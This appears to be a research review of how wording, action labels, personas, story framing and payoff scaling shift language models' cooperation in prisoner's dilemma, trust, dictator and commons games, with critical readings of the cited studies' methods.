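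*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* also found that four open models cooperated at least 89 percent of the time even after the researchers doubled every payoff and added 1. However, the actions were still called "Cooperate" and "Defect".

It is also unclear whether larger models would behave like those in Han and colleagues' experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are all small, cheap models in their families, and Grok ran in a version that doesn't reason before answering. A model that works through the payoffs first might detect that every penalty has grown by the same factor. The experiment also didn't test any model without a persona instruction.

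## Names for actions, roles and partners

Every prompt for a game must name the choices, and most name the players too. These names don't change the payoffs, so a player who cares only about payoffs has no more reason to react to them than to a scale factor, unless a name helps the player predict what the other side will do. The name "Community Game" seems to have done this for people. A language model might also react to a word like "cooperate" because of how people use it in the model's training text.

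### From "Cooperate" to "Circle"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos test action labels most directly in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changing a prisoner's dilemma prompt one element at a time. They used four open models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B (8B means 8 billion weights). Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself and answered with a single word. The payoffs were the textbook 5, 3, 1 and 0.

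The original prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and stated its solution, mutual defection. The researchers first removed this hint, then presented the game as a neutral decision task, doubled every payoff and added 1, and finally renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square". The table shows the first player's average cooperation rate in percent.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
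|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, solution included | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Solution removed | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Game's name removed too | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs doubled, plus 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models kept cooperating through every change except the last, which cut their rates to between 36 and 52 percent. Their instructions were to maximise their total payoff over "many rounds", with no last round given, so cooperating in the named game could be a sensible plan. That doesn't explain why they cooperated less when only the labels changed.

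Cooperation rates near one half look more like inconsistent play than a switch to selfishness. When the researchers always took the most probable answer instead of drawing at random, Qwen 72B chose the cooperative shape in every round and Qwen 32B in 8 percent of rounds. Neutral labels made these models harder to predict, and a researcher who tested only one model could have concluded that such labels lead to cooperation or to selfishness, depending on the model.

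Llama 8B doesn't fit the pattern. It almost never cooperated in the named game, even though one option was called "Cooperate", but it cooperated 72 percent of the time when the options were labelled with shapes. Removing the game's name seems to have mattered more for this model, but its runs without the name varied so much (a standard deviation of 39 points) that the average of 51 percent means little.

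The large models' steady cooperation also depended on answering in one word. When they reasoned step by step first, still in the named game, Llama 70B defected almost every time. The Qwen models' averages imply that the smaller one cooperated roughly 22 percent of the time and the larger one 15 percent, assuming both copies cooperated equally often. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested the shapes only with one-word answers, so their results don't show whether the labels would still affect a model that reasons first. Even when the action was called "Cooperate", the large models soon defected if they were paired with Llama 8B, which kept defecting.

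The researchers also generated 48 games with random payoffs and called the actions Circle and Square. Six of these games were prisoner's dilemmas, in which the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 percent of the time. It is harder to attribute differences in this comparison to the labels, because the payoffs also changed and often differed between the two players.

Across all 48 games, the models were poor at finding an equilibrium. Qwen 72B came close to one in 42 percent of the games and Llama 70B in none. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that a word-triggered mechanism, "rather than missing competence", keeps models from equilibrium play. If the words were the only obstacle, the models should have been able to find the equilibrium once the words were removed.

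### Inside Llama 8B

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the smallest model, Llama 8B, for the effect of the words. Llama 8B passes its text through 32 layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers representing what the model has read so far. Normally the model converts only the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies that conversion after every layer, which gives a rough idea of the word the model would favour if it stopped there.

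The researchers used 50 made-up records of earlier rounds in which both players had always defected. They compared the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect", ignoring all other words. "Defect" was more likely through roughly the first three quarters of the layers. "Cooperate" then jumped to 95 percent before falling to 39 percent in the last layer. The same late jump appeared in every version of the prompt that used the original labels. With the labels Circle and Square, there was no late jump, and the shape that stood for cooperation ended at 15 percent.

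The other player's record was equally bad under both sets of labels. If the model had used the labels only to predict that player's moves, 5 to 24 rounds of defection should have outweighed them.

To test cause and effect, the researchers also identified a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the list of numbers, and set its strength by hand at one layer while leaving the rest alone. They raised the strength in twenty steps, and the share for "Cooperate" rose at every step, from 0 to about 93 percent. The model still wrote fluent text, so the intervention hadn't simply broken it.

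This is good evidence that the direction can control the choice between the two words, but much weaker evidence about why the model cooperates when it plays. Removing the game's name raised cooperation in the model's most probable play from 2 to 100 percent, even though the surge did not change.

The measurement is also a little artificial. The percentages compare the two action words, but neither was likely to come next because the prompts asked the model to think step by step before choosing. When the model was left to continue the text on its own, it wrote "Please respond with your answer."

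"Cooperation" may also be the wrong name for the direction. When the researchers repeated their search on fresh records, they found a direction that was nearly unrelated to the original and hardly controlled the choice. They also tried the original direction in the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but either can safely catch a hare alone. Pushing the model in the supposedly cooperative direction made it favour the hare.

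The only evidence for larger models comes from the logit lens. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B also show a late surge, and the paper reports that the size of the last layer's correction matches how much each model cooperates when it reasons. But Llama 70B finished with the highest share for "Cooperate", 82 percent, and defected almost every time when it reasoned. The paper's claim is mistaken because it treats the model's score of 0 as full cooperation, when 0 on the paper's scale means equilibrium play.

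### Plain letters and loaded words

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. He named the options with letter pairs such as J and F or Q and X, chosen at random for each trial, and shuffled their order. A model that needed the word "cooperate" in order to cooperate would therefore do badly.

Shuffling stops a liking for one letter or for the first option from passing as cooperation, but it doesn't remove that liking from the data. Suppose a model simply takes the first option in a fifth of its decisions and cooperates in 90 percent of the others. Half of its careless choices will happen to be cooperative, so the measured rate is

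0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent

Random labels therefore pull every model's rate somewhat towards one half.

Even so, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round, before seeing any move by the other player, so a description of the payoffs was enough to prompt cooperation, at least for these models.

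The two ends of the range aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5 Nano played other models as well as fixed programs, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only the programs. But the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap. After an opponent had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 percent. Affonso never ran the games with the usual names for the options, so his results don't show whether either model would cooperate more under those names.

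*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a moralised version, which named the choices "cooperate fairly with the other person" and "exploit the other person for personal gain". Four models played against copies of themselves, 30 times per version.

| Model | Change in cooperation with moralised wording (points) |
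|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 (not significant) |

Only GPT-5.2 reacted strongly to an option called "exploit", though we might expect any model trained to be decent to avoid it. Its cooperation rose by 19 points, so it must have started at 81 percent or lower. In a separate comparison, however, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 percent of the time with what appears to be the same standard prompt. The result needs some care because the standard prompt seems to have given results at least 17 points apart on two occasions, a gap almost as large as the effect of the moralised wording.

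Besides changing the action labels, the moralised prompt left out the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" and replaced "the other" with "the other person". The effect on GPT-5.2 could come from any of these changes.

Ye and colleagues also had the models play against four simple programs, such as one that always defects. Against these programs, the moralised wording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 12 points, up or down, and Claude's by 6. A program can't react to the wording of a prompt, so these shifts came from the models alone. When each model played against itself, GPT-5.2's shift was larger and Claude's almost disappeared.

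Their third version described the choices in terms of risk, calling cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier". This is backwards, because a cooperator can end up with 0 while a defector always gets at least 1. DeepSeek cooperated 7 points less with this prompt and Claude 3 points more. A model that relied on the description over the payoffs would have been responding to false information about the game, not just to a change in wording.

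### Kings, peasants and selfish players

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) has the best test of a role label. In its game, three peasants and a king, all copies of the same model, share a pool of $120. Each peasant can take up to $30. The king then sees what they took and can take as much of the rest as he likes. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to a limit of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. The game lasts at most 12 rounds.

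In each round, a player earns a third of what they take plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If $72 is left when the king's turn comes, he earns $24 by taking all of it and $18 by taking nothing. Taking it all therefore earns him $6 more now, but the pool won't be full in the next round.

Literature has a long history of greedy, cruel kings, so a model called "king" might take the money because it is imitating them. To check this, Borah renamed the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A" and kept the rules the same.

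| Model | Share of the remaining pool taken by the "king" | Share taken by "Agent D" | Outcome under both sets of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 98% | Collapse after about one round in all five runs |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 30% | Pool lasted all 12 rounds in all five runs |

The names made almost no difference. Borah tested only the model that collapsed fastest and the one that did best, so the first had little room to do worse and the second had little room to do better. But GPT-4o's share stayed at 30 percent, even though it had room to rise or fall.

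The king's powers mattered much more than his title. In another version, the last player to move was a boss who could take at most $30. With this limit, GPT-4o mini's pool lasted 4.4 rounds on average instead of one.

Renaming a king had little effect compared with the large effect of renaming "Cooperate". The king's title may have been redundant, since the rules already explained exactly what the king could do. That can't fully explain the difference, though, because the prisoner's dilemma prompts also stated every payoff.

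A more promising explanation is that the two experiments asked the model for different kinds of answers. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, the model answered with the label itself, so anything that made the word "Cooperate" more likely also made cooperation more likely. In Borah's, the model answered with a number, such as 30, whether it was called a king or Agent D, and the word "king" doesn't suggest any particular amount.

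The tests also differed in how much the models reasoned before answering. Borah's prompts asked for reasoning first, and reasoning broke the steady cooperation in the named prisoner's dilemma. Both kinds of label may affect a model's choices when it answers at once but have little effect when it works through the payoffs. Running the Circle and Square test with reasoning, or the king test without it, would help to settle this.

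Borah's result doesn't apply to every role label either. In a dictator game prompt that begins "You are a king", no rule explains what the title means, so the model has to infer it.

Persona instructions go further than titles because they tell the model which goals to pursue. An early test, *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* (Phelps and Russell, 2023), gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish characters and had it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its choices matched the descriptions to some extent, but it adapted badly to its partners, and tended to cooperate more with those who defected and less with those who cooperated. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer models have trouble with personas too. For example, "selfish" players cooperated more than "cooperative" ones at sub-unit stakes.

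Even the layout of a persona instruction can change how often models cooperate. Ye and colleagues told every player to maximise its long-term payoff and look for weaknesses in its opponent. GPT-5.2 cooperated against a copy of itself 98 percent of the time when they wrote this as ordinary sentences, but only 23 percent when they wrote it as a bulleted list. The bulleted version lowered cooperation by 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed it for DeepSeek.

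The list changed the wording slightly and gave "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, which may have made competition seem more important. But GPT-5.2 stayed at 97 percent with a table that had a very similar line, so the extra emphasis can't easily explain the drop. Most researchers wouldn't think to report whether their prompts used bullets.

### People, AI users and a random device

A description of the partner is harder to dismiss as mere wording, because it may indicate how the partner will behave. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied this by changing a model's beliefs about people. They trained some copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles, papers and forum threads in which people mostly use AI assistants to help others, and other copies on matching documents in which people mostly use AI to exploit others.

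The copies then played the trust game as investors, with $10 each. The prompt described the partner as a person, a regular user of AI assistants, or an AI agent. In some versions it also included a record of the partner's past exchanges, either generous or exploitative. In one variation, a random device set how much the investor got back, and its record showed the same amounts as the person's.

These are the average amounts sent, in dollars, after a record of ten exchanges:

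| Partner and record | Copies trained on helpful users | Copies trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| AI-assistant user, generous | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Random device, generous | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative | 5.4 | 7.2 |

Calling the partner an "AI-assistant user" halved the amount sent by the copies that had been given text about exploitative users, even though the partner had a generous record, but made no difference to the copies given text about helpful users. So a label's effect depends on what the model has learned about the people the label describes, and the same prompt could affect two models, or two versions of one model, differently.

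A sender's payoff helps to show whether distrust explains these choices. If the partner returns a share *r* of the tripled amount, a sender who gives up *x* finishes with

10 − *x* + 3*rx* = 10 + (3*r* − 1)*x*

Sending money is profitable if *r* is above one third. In a separate question, Kumar and colleagues asked each copy how much it expected back if it sent all $10 to an AI-assistant user with a generous record. Both groups of copies expected about $15, which makes *r* one half. A sender who only wanted money should then send everything and finish with about $15. The copies trained on exploitative users sent $3.70, which would leave them with about $11.85 at the same rate.

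The models' forecast therefore doesn't explain their caution. They may have disliked enriching such a partner, or worried more about the chance of a bad result than the average suggests. A model's stated forecast may also have little to do with how it chooses, since the researchers asked for the forecast and the choice in separate prompts.

After an exploitative record, the copies trained on exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person but $7.20 when the random device controlled the return. Both records showed the same poor returns, so a sender interested only in money should have sent little in either case. These copies seem to have taken poor returns from a person as a sign of bad intentions, but poor returns from a device as something closer to bad luck. Generosity might also explain some of the $7.20, because any money the device didn't return still went to the other participant.

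A longer record of exploitation sometimes increased the amount sent, even though it gave little reason for more trust. After three exploitative exchanges, both groups sent a person nothing, but after ten, the copies trained on helpful users sent $4.30.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another open model, OLMo 3.1, and reproduced only some of the results. The copies trained on exploitative users again sent more when a device controlled the return than when a person did ($3.50 against $1.50, after exploitative records). But the copies trained on helpful users sent the device even more, $6.50, whereas in Qwen they sent it less than the copies trained on exploitative users did. Some details in the table may therefore be specific to Qwen.

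The training also had side effects. Without a record, both groups of Qwen copies sent more than the original model did, including the copies that now rated people as less trustworthy. Comparing the two groups with each other is therefore safer than treating either as the original model with one belief changed.

### When a label gives information

A name is more than wording if a reasonable player could learn something from it. The action labels "Circle" and "Square" give no information about the other player. In self-play, "Cooperate" might, because the partner reads the same word and may react the same way. Calling the partner an "AI-assistant user" might help predict their behaviour if such users behave differently from other people. If a story calls the partner an ally, a reasonable player would take that into account.

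Even a useful label should count for less as better evidence comes in. Suppose a player treats a label as if it were *m* earlier exchanges in which the partner was fair at a rate *q*. After *n* real exchanges, of which *k* were fair, a simple estimate of the partner's fairness is

(*mq* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*)

If *m* = 4 and *q* is 0.75 for "person" and 0.25 for "AI-assistant user", the two estimates start 50 percentage points apart. After ten fair exchanges they are 93 and 79 percent, a gap of 14 points. A larger *m* would make the label's effect last longer, but a player must be giving the label a lot of weight if it still halves the amount sent after ten good exchanges, as it does in Qwen's distrustful copies.

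A player might also doubt the record. When Kumar and colleagues marked a person's record as verified by the platform, the two groups of copies still differed substantially.

In the dictator game, the dictator has no response to predict, but a description of the recipient can still be relevant to how much to give. The dictator may learn from it whether the recipient needs the money or could even spend it, so giving less to an AI agent than to a person isn't necessarily a mistake.

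But a model's gifts can also change for reasons that have little to do with its view of the recipient. Kumar and colleagues made a second set of documents about exploitative users that left out most descriptions of the AI's own behavior. Copies trained on this set stated nearly the same beliefs about AI users as copies trained on the first. In a $10 dictator game where the gift was tripled, however, they gave a person $9.39 on average, compared with $3.02 from the copies trained on the first set.

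## The same payoffs told as different stories

A story frame is a narrative setting for a game's choices and outcomes. A model might read about two ministers who can limit or build autonomous weapons, instead of two players who pick "Circle" or "Square" for points. Because a story adds people, motives and consequences that are not in the payoffs, it is harder to tell whether two prompts still contain the same game than it is when only the labels change.

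### What two stories must have in common

Two stories describe the same game if they have the same number of players, and those players have matching choices, know the same things when they choose, and meet the same number of times. If both stories state payoffs in numbers, one set should also be a positive multiple of the other, perhaps with a constant added. Most stories have no numbers, so researchers settle for the weaker condition that the players rank the outcomes in the same order. In a prisoner's dilemma, that order is T > R > P > S.

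The ranking is enough to make defection the better choice for a selfish player in a single round, but not for a player who also cares about fairness. Take a player with Fehr–Schmidt guilt β who expects the other to cooperate. Defecting is worth T − β(T − S) and cooperating is worth R, so cooperating is better if

β > (T − R) / (T − S)

This threshold is 0.4 for the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but 0.625 for payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2. A player with β = 0.5 would cooperate in the first game and defect in the second, although both are prisoner's dilemmas. If a model chooses differently in two stories that rank the outcomes the same way, the size of the gaps between payoffs may be the reason.

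Writers can find it hard to preserve even the ranking of payoffs when they turn a game into a story. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* found that numerical payoffs made it difficult to come up with prisoner's dilemma stories. The paper instead breaks the game into separate conditions, one of which is that both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

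### Four games in five settings

In an early test, Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, varied the story and the game separately. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all long out of date. Their four games use the same four numbers in different positions:

| Game | Both cooperate | Defect alone | Cooperate alone | Both defect | Best choice for a selfish player |
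|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| Snowdrift, or Chicken | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | The opposite of the other player's choice |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | The same as the other player's choice |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Cooperate |

Each game appeared in five settings: a meeting between chief executives, a negotiation over environmental policy, a summit between two countries, a talk between colleagues who both want a promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and setting 300 times, making 6,000 choices in total.

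The researchers then measured the importance of each setting and game by how much worse a statistical model predicted the choices without information about it. For GPT-3.5, every setting mattered more than any of the games. For GPT-4, the games mattered more on average, and LLaMa-2 was somewhere in between. But neither settings nor games had much influence on GPT-3.5, whose highest importance score was 0.016, compared with 0.186 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 tended to defect whatever the prompt, even in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating always earns more points. In one written explanation, it treated 2 points as more than 3.

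GPT-4 usually cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and defected in the other two games, but it always cooperated in all four when the other player was a friend. The story alone may not explain this, because each setting also came with its own goal. The chief executive's goal was profit, while the friend's was to choose what would be "most beneficial for your friendship".

The friends' version is also hard to make sense of, because its points are supposed to measure how good a choice is for the friendship and the player's values, yet in the prisoner's dilemma the player earns the most points by betraying the friend. A model has to disregard either the points or the ordinary meaning of friendship, and disregarding the points isn't obviously a mistake.

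### Six thousand generated stories

Five fixed settings cover few of the situations a model might encounter. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write new prisoner's dilemma stories based on the textbook payoffs, with instructions not to state the payoffs. They varied the topic (ten options, from sport to global politics in the fifth century), the world (real or imaginary) and the relationship between the characters (allies, enemies or neutral). Llama wrote 100 stories for each combination, or 6,000 in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama then chose an action for one of the characters.

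All three models cooperated more with allies. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72 percent of decisions, with neutral characters in 61 percent and with enemies in 44 percent. The topic mattered even more for Llama, which cooperated in 26 percent of decisions about sport and 75 percent of those about twenty-first-century global politics.

When the characters were allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98 percent of the time if the story was set in the real world, but 37 percent if it was set in an imaginary one. Claude and Llama showed similar drops. Across all the stories, GPT-4o cooperated 59 percent of the time in both kinds of world, so it must have cooperated more in the imaginary world in some other stories.

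A player may have a good reason to trust an ally more than an enemy, but it's harder to see why they should trust an ally in an invented kingdom less than a Roman one. But the stories may have differed in more than setting. Llama wrote each set of 100 stories separately, and some of the published examples don't clearly contain a prisoner's dilemma.

In one story, the emperor Theodosius II and his Persian rival can each build up an army or invest in the economy. If both build armies, the likely result is a costly war and "moderate growth" for both. If both invest, the result is also moderate growth, so mutual cooperation has no stated advantage. In another story, the tennis player Rafael Nadal has to choose between defence and attack against Stefanos Tsitsipas, and defence appears to count as cooperation.

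Robinson and Burden don't describe any check that each finished story kept the right payoff ranking. The 61-point drop therefore shows that GPT-4o's choices depended heavily on which batch of stories it read, but it doesn't show that the model played the same game differently in the two worlds. Some of the variation also came from the order of the options. Swapping that order changed 21 percent of GPT-4o's choices and 15 percent of the other two models'.

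### High-stakes stories and bare payoffs

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared games with and without their stories. It started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks that involve several parties with strategic interests and matched each to any of six two-player games that seemed to fit.

For each match, GPT-5.1 wrote a story of about 300 words from each player's point of view and a separate set of numerical payoffs. It also scored the results for realism and game structure. Filtering by these scores left 1,535 of the 1,816 scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 379 games of Chicken.

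In one scenario, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at different hospitals, under pressure to recruit patients quickly. Each can explain every risk in plain language or push people to sign. The psychiatrist narrating the story would most like to push while the colleague explains the risks, and would least like to be the only one explaining them. Other stories involve election manipulation, autonomous weapons and the release of unsafe AI systems.

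Each of 15 models read the two players' stories separately and advised each player what to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model scored a point only if it advised both players to cooperate. Scores averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.02 for Grok 4.1 Fast to 0.98 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

A model loses the point if it advises even one player to defect, so these scores can be lower than cooperation rates. On average, the models advised both players to cooperate in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and both to defect in 32 percent. The other 21 percent were split decisions or unusable answers. If all of these were split decisions, the cooperation rate would be 47 + 21/2, or about 57 percent.

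To find out how much the story mattered, Cobben and colleagues used three versions of each game. One had only the story, one had the story and the payoffs, and one had only the payoffs, with the choices renamed "Action A" and "Action B".

Adding numbers to the story made the models more selfish on average. The share of prisoner's dilemma and Chicken games that ended in the best joint outcome fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok.

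Removing the story had a much larger effect. With the payoffs alone, the models reached the Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, in 91.2 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. The table shows the percentages for nine of the models. The figures for payoffs alone come from adding the reported changes to the story results.

| Model | Both cooperate, story | Both defect, story | Both cooperate, payoffs alone | Both defect, payoffs alone |
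|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 6 | 8 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 5 | 29 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75 | 9 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 21 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 53 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 65 | 0 | 93 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 91 | 0 | 100 |

Claude 4.5 Opus almost always cooperated when the payoffs were presented with a story, more than any other model, and Grok cooperated the least. When given the payoffs alone, both models always defected.

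Llama 3.2 3B's perfect score is probably an accident. In another of the games, No Conflict, one choice is best for both players whatever happens. Llama made that choice every time with the story and never with the payoffs alone. The simplest explanation is that it always picked Action B. The cooperative choice comes first in the published prisoner's dilemma stories, so always picking the second action would look like perfect equilibrium play. The same habit can't explain the other models' results, because they still made the right choice in No Conflict at least 96 percent of the time.

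Removing the story did not always make models more aggressive. In Chicken, the average score rose by 2 points without it. Mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both players in Chicken, so even a selfish player has a reason to be careful.

### How this fits with cooperation under the word "Cooperate"

Action labels may explain why these results seem to conflict with *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, in which three large models nearly always cooperated without any story. Those prompts called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". Cooperation fell to about half or less under neutral labels like the ones in Cobben and colleagues' bare games.

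That is still well above the rates of most models in the table, but the experiments differed in other ways. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models played 50 rounds and answered in one word, while Cobben and colleagues' models made a single decision and used a reasoning mode if they had one. Reasoning had made the large models in the earlier experiment much less cooperative, even with the original labels.

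The two models that behaved most alike across the two studies, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama-3-70B, are closely related. Llama 3.3 70B, when given only the payoffs, advised both players to cooperate in 8 percent of games and both to defect in 50 percent, so its cooperation rate was at most 29 percent. Llama-3-70B had cooperated between 7 and 39 percent of the time in the six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels.

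So the two findings are compatible, but they make the effect of the stories harder to interpret. The choices in the stories have names such as "Restrict" and "Loosen", or "Enforce" and "Loosen". When Cobben and colleagues removed the story, they also removed these names, which may explain some of the fall in cooperation. They didn't test the bare payoffs with "Cooperate" and "Defect", or the full stories with "Action A" and "Action B". Either test would help separate the two effects.

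### Does the story change the game?

A story may give these models a good reason to cooperate even though they defect when they read the same payoffs in a table, so their choices aren't necessarily inconsistent. In the drug trial, the payoffs cover only the two psychiatrists, but the story also includes patients who could be harmed. A model that tells a doctor to respect informed consent may be responding to the risk to patients, who don't appear in the table, rather than to the effect on the other doctor.

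A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that defecting harms outsiders, and that the player dislikes causing this harm as much as losing *c* points. Defecting is then worth T − *c* against a cooperator and P − *c* against a defector. With the textbook payoffs:

| *c* | Defect alone | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate alone | The game as the player sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
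| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Chicken |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Prisoner's delight |

A player with *c* = 3 should always cooperate in the story and, if otherwise selfish, always defect in the bare game. The player's values are the same in both cases, so the change in behaviour is consistent. An adviser could reason the same way even if the narrator doesn't care about the patients.

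If this explanation is right, cooperation should rise when a story adds an obligation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with a neutral version and three moral stories. In one story, two business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. The other two were about protecting users' privacy and making a cleaning product safe for the environment.

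Every model cooperated more in the moral stories. The average rate across both games rose from 17 to 41 percent, and GPT-4o's rose from 20 to 68 percent. A signed contract is a reason to tell the truth, so a higher rate isn't evidence that the wording misled the models.

A story that adds no such duty may have less effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project in which members made "investments". Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94.0 percent of its tokens, compared with 93.5 percent in the original version. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed moderately more but still tended to free-ride. This is weak evidence, because the paper tested the new version only once and Llama had almost no room to contribute more.

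Obligations can't easily explain every result. When Cobben and colleagues added numbers to their stories, the GPT-5 models chose the best joint outcome much less often, even though the stories still included the patients, the weapons and the narrator's preferences. That might be defensible if the numbers mattered because they showed exactly how much the narrator would gain by defecting. But they may also have made the task look more like a textbook exercise, which would be a worse reason to ignore the patients. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly reacted to the numbers, and so behaved more like players with a steady concern for outsiders.

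There is also evidence that wording can have a large effect without adding any obligation. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a choice between two options in an imaginary vote by all of humanity. Anyone who chooses A survives, while anyone who chooses B dies unless at least half of the voters choose B.

One version of the prompt explicitly described A as safe and B as potentially fatal. The other said that everyone would survive if most people chose B, and that the B voters would die if most chose A. The outcomes are the same except in an exact tie, which the second wording doesn't cover. But the models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 percent with the second.

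Choosing B never makes the voter safer, and everyone would also survive if they all chose A. A careful reader could work this out from either version, so it's hard to justify the 64.5-point shift by a difference in consequences. But the models had to answer with a single letter, and in the second version they had to infer that A was always safe. They might have chosen more consistently if they had worked through the possible outcomes first.

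### How well the checks answer the objection

Cobben and colleagues checked their scenarios much more thoroughly than Robinson and Burden did. They used a computer program to confirm that the payoffs in all 490 prisoner's dilemmas had the right ranking for both players. This is good evidence that the payoffs were right in the two versions that include numbers. But the story-only version didn't give the model the payoffs, so the check doesn't show that the text expressed them correctly.

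GPT-5.1 checked the text and accepted 490 of the 501 prisoner's dilemmas, but it had also written them, so it could have missed the same ambiguity both times. Two members of the research team then read 30 of the accepted scenarios without the payoffs and tried to identify each game. They gave the same answer for 26, but that figure doesn't measure how often they were right. Only five of the 30 scenarios were prisoner's dilemmas.

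More reassuringly, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which didn't write the stories, classified the games correctly 97 and 91 percent of the time. The published stories also make the narrator's preferences clear, with phrases such as "my best outcome" and "my worst case". A capable model is therefore unlikely to have cooperated just because it misunderstood what the narrator wanted.

The checks do much less to address the point about obligations, because they cover only the two players. Cobben and colleagues also redrew each scenario's payoffs 1,000 times while preserving their order and the advantage of mutual cooperation over one-sided defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best joint outcome never changed, but none of the redraws included payoffs for the patients. The researchers describe the published examples as cases where models should have a clear moral choice. That is a sensible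 way to test safety, but it makes cooperation with the other player hard to separate from concern for everyone else.

The models' written reasoning suggests that both played a part. Cobben and colleagues had another model label the reasoning of four models across all six games. When the pair reached the best joint outcome, arguments about the player's own payoff were 27 percentage points less common, arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common, and arguments about AI safety were 10 points more common. Total welfare could include outsiders as well as the other player, and a written argument may not be what led to the choice.

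A better test would use stories where cooperation between the players harms outsiders. Lorè and Heydari suggested one such case, a cartel. Two firms do better if both keep prices high than if both cut them, but each would gain by undercutting the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which defection benefits customers. A model that gives more weight to cooperating with the other player should keep prices high, and one that gives more weight to outsiders should cut them. If Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 percent of these stories too, concern for outsiders would be a poor explanation of its original score.

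## Telling a stake effect from an effect of notation or recognition

Changing a payoff from $0.50 to $50 multiplies the amount by a hundred, but it also removes the decimal point and may make the prompt look more or less like a textbook exercise or a test. Any of these changes could affect a model's choice. To separate their effects, a researcher needs a comparison that changes one of the other features but not the amount, or the amount but not the other features.

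The software that reads the replies can also create an apparent stake effect. Han and colleagues tested ten payoff scales and counted unreadable replies as defections, so if large numbers had led to more garbled replies, cooperation would have appeared to fall. They could rule this out for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, because their program read all 40,000 of its decisions at the first attempt. They didn't keep the records needed to check the other models scale by scale.

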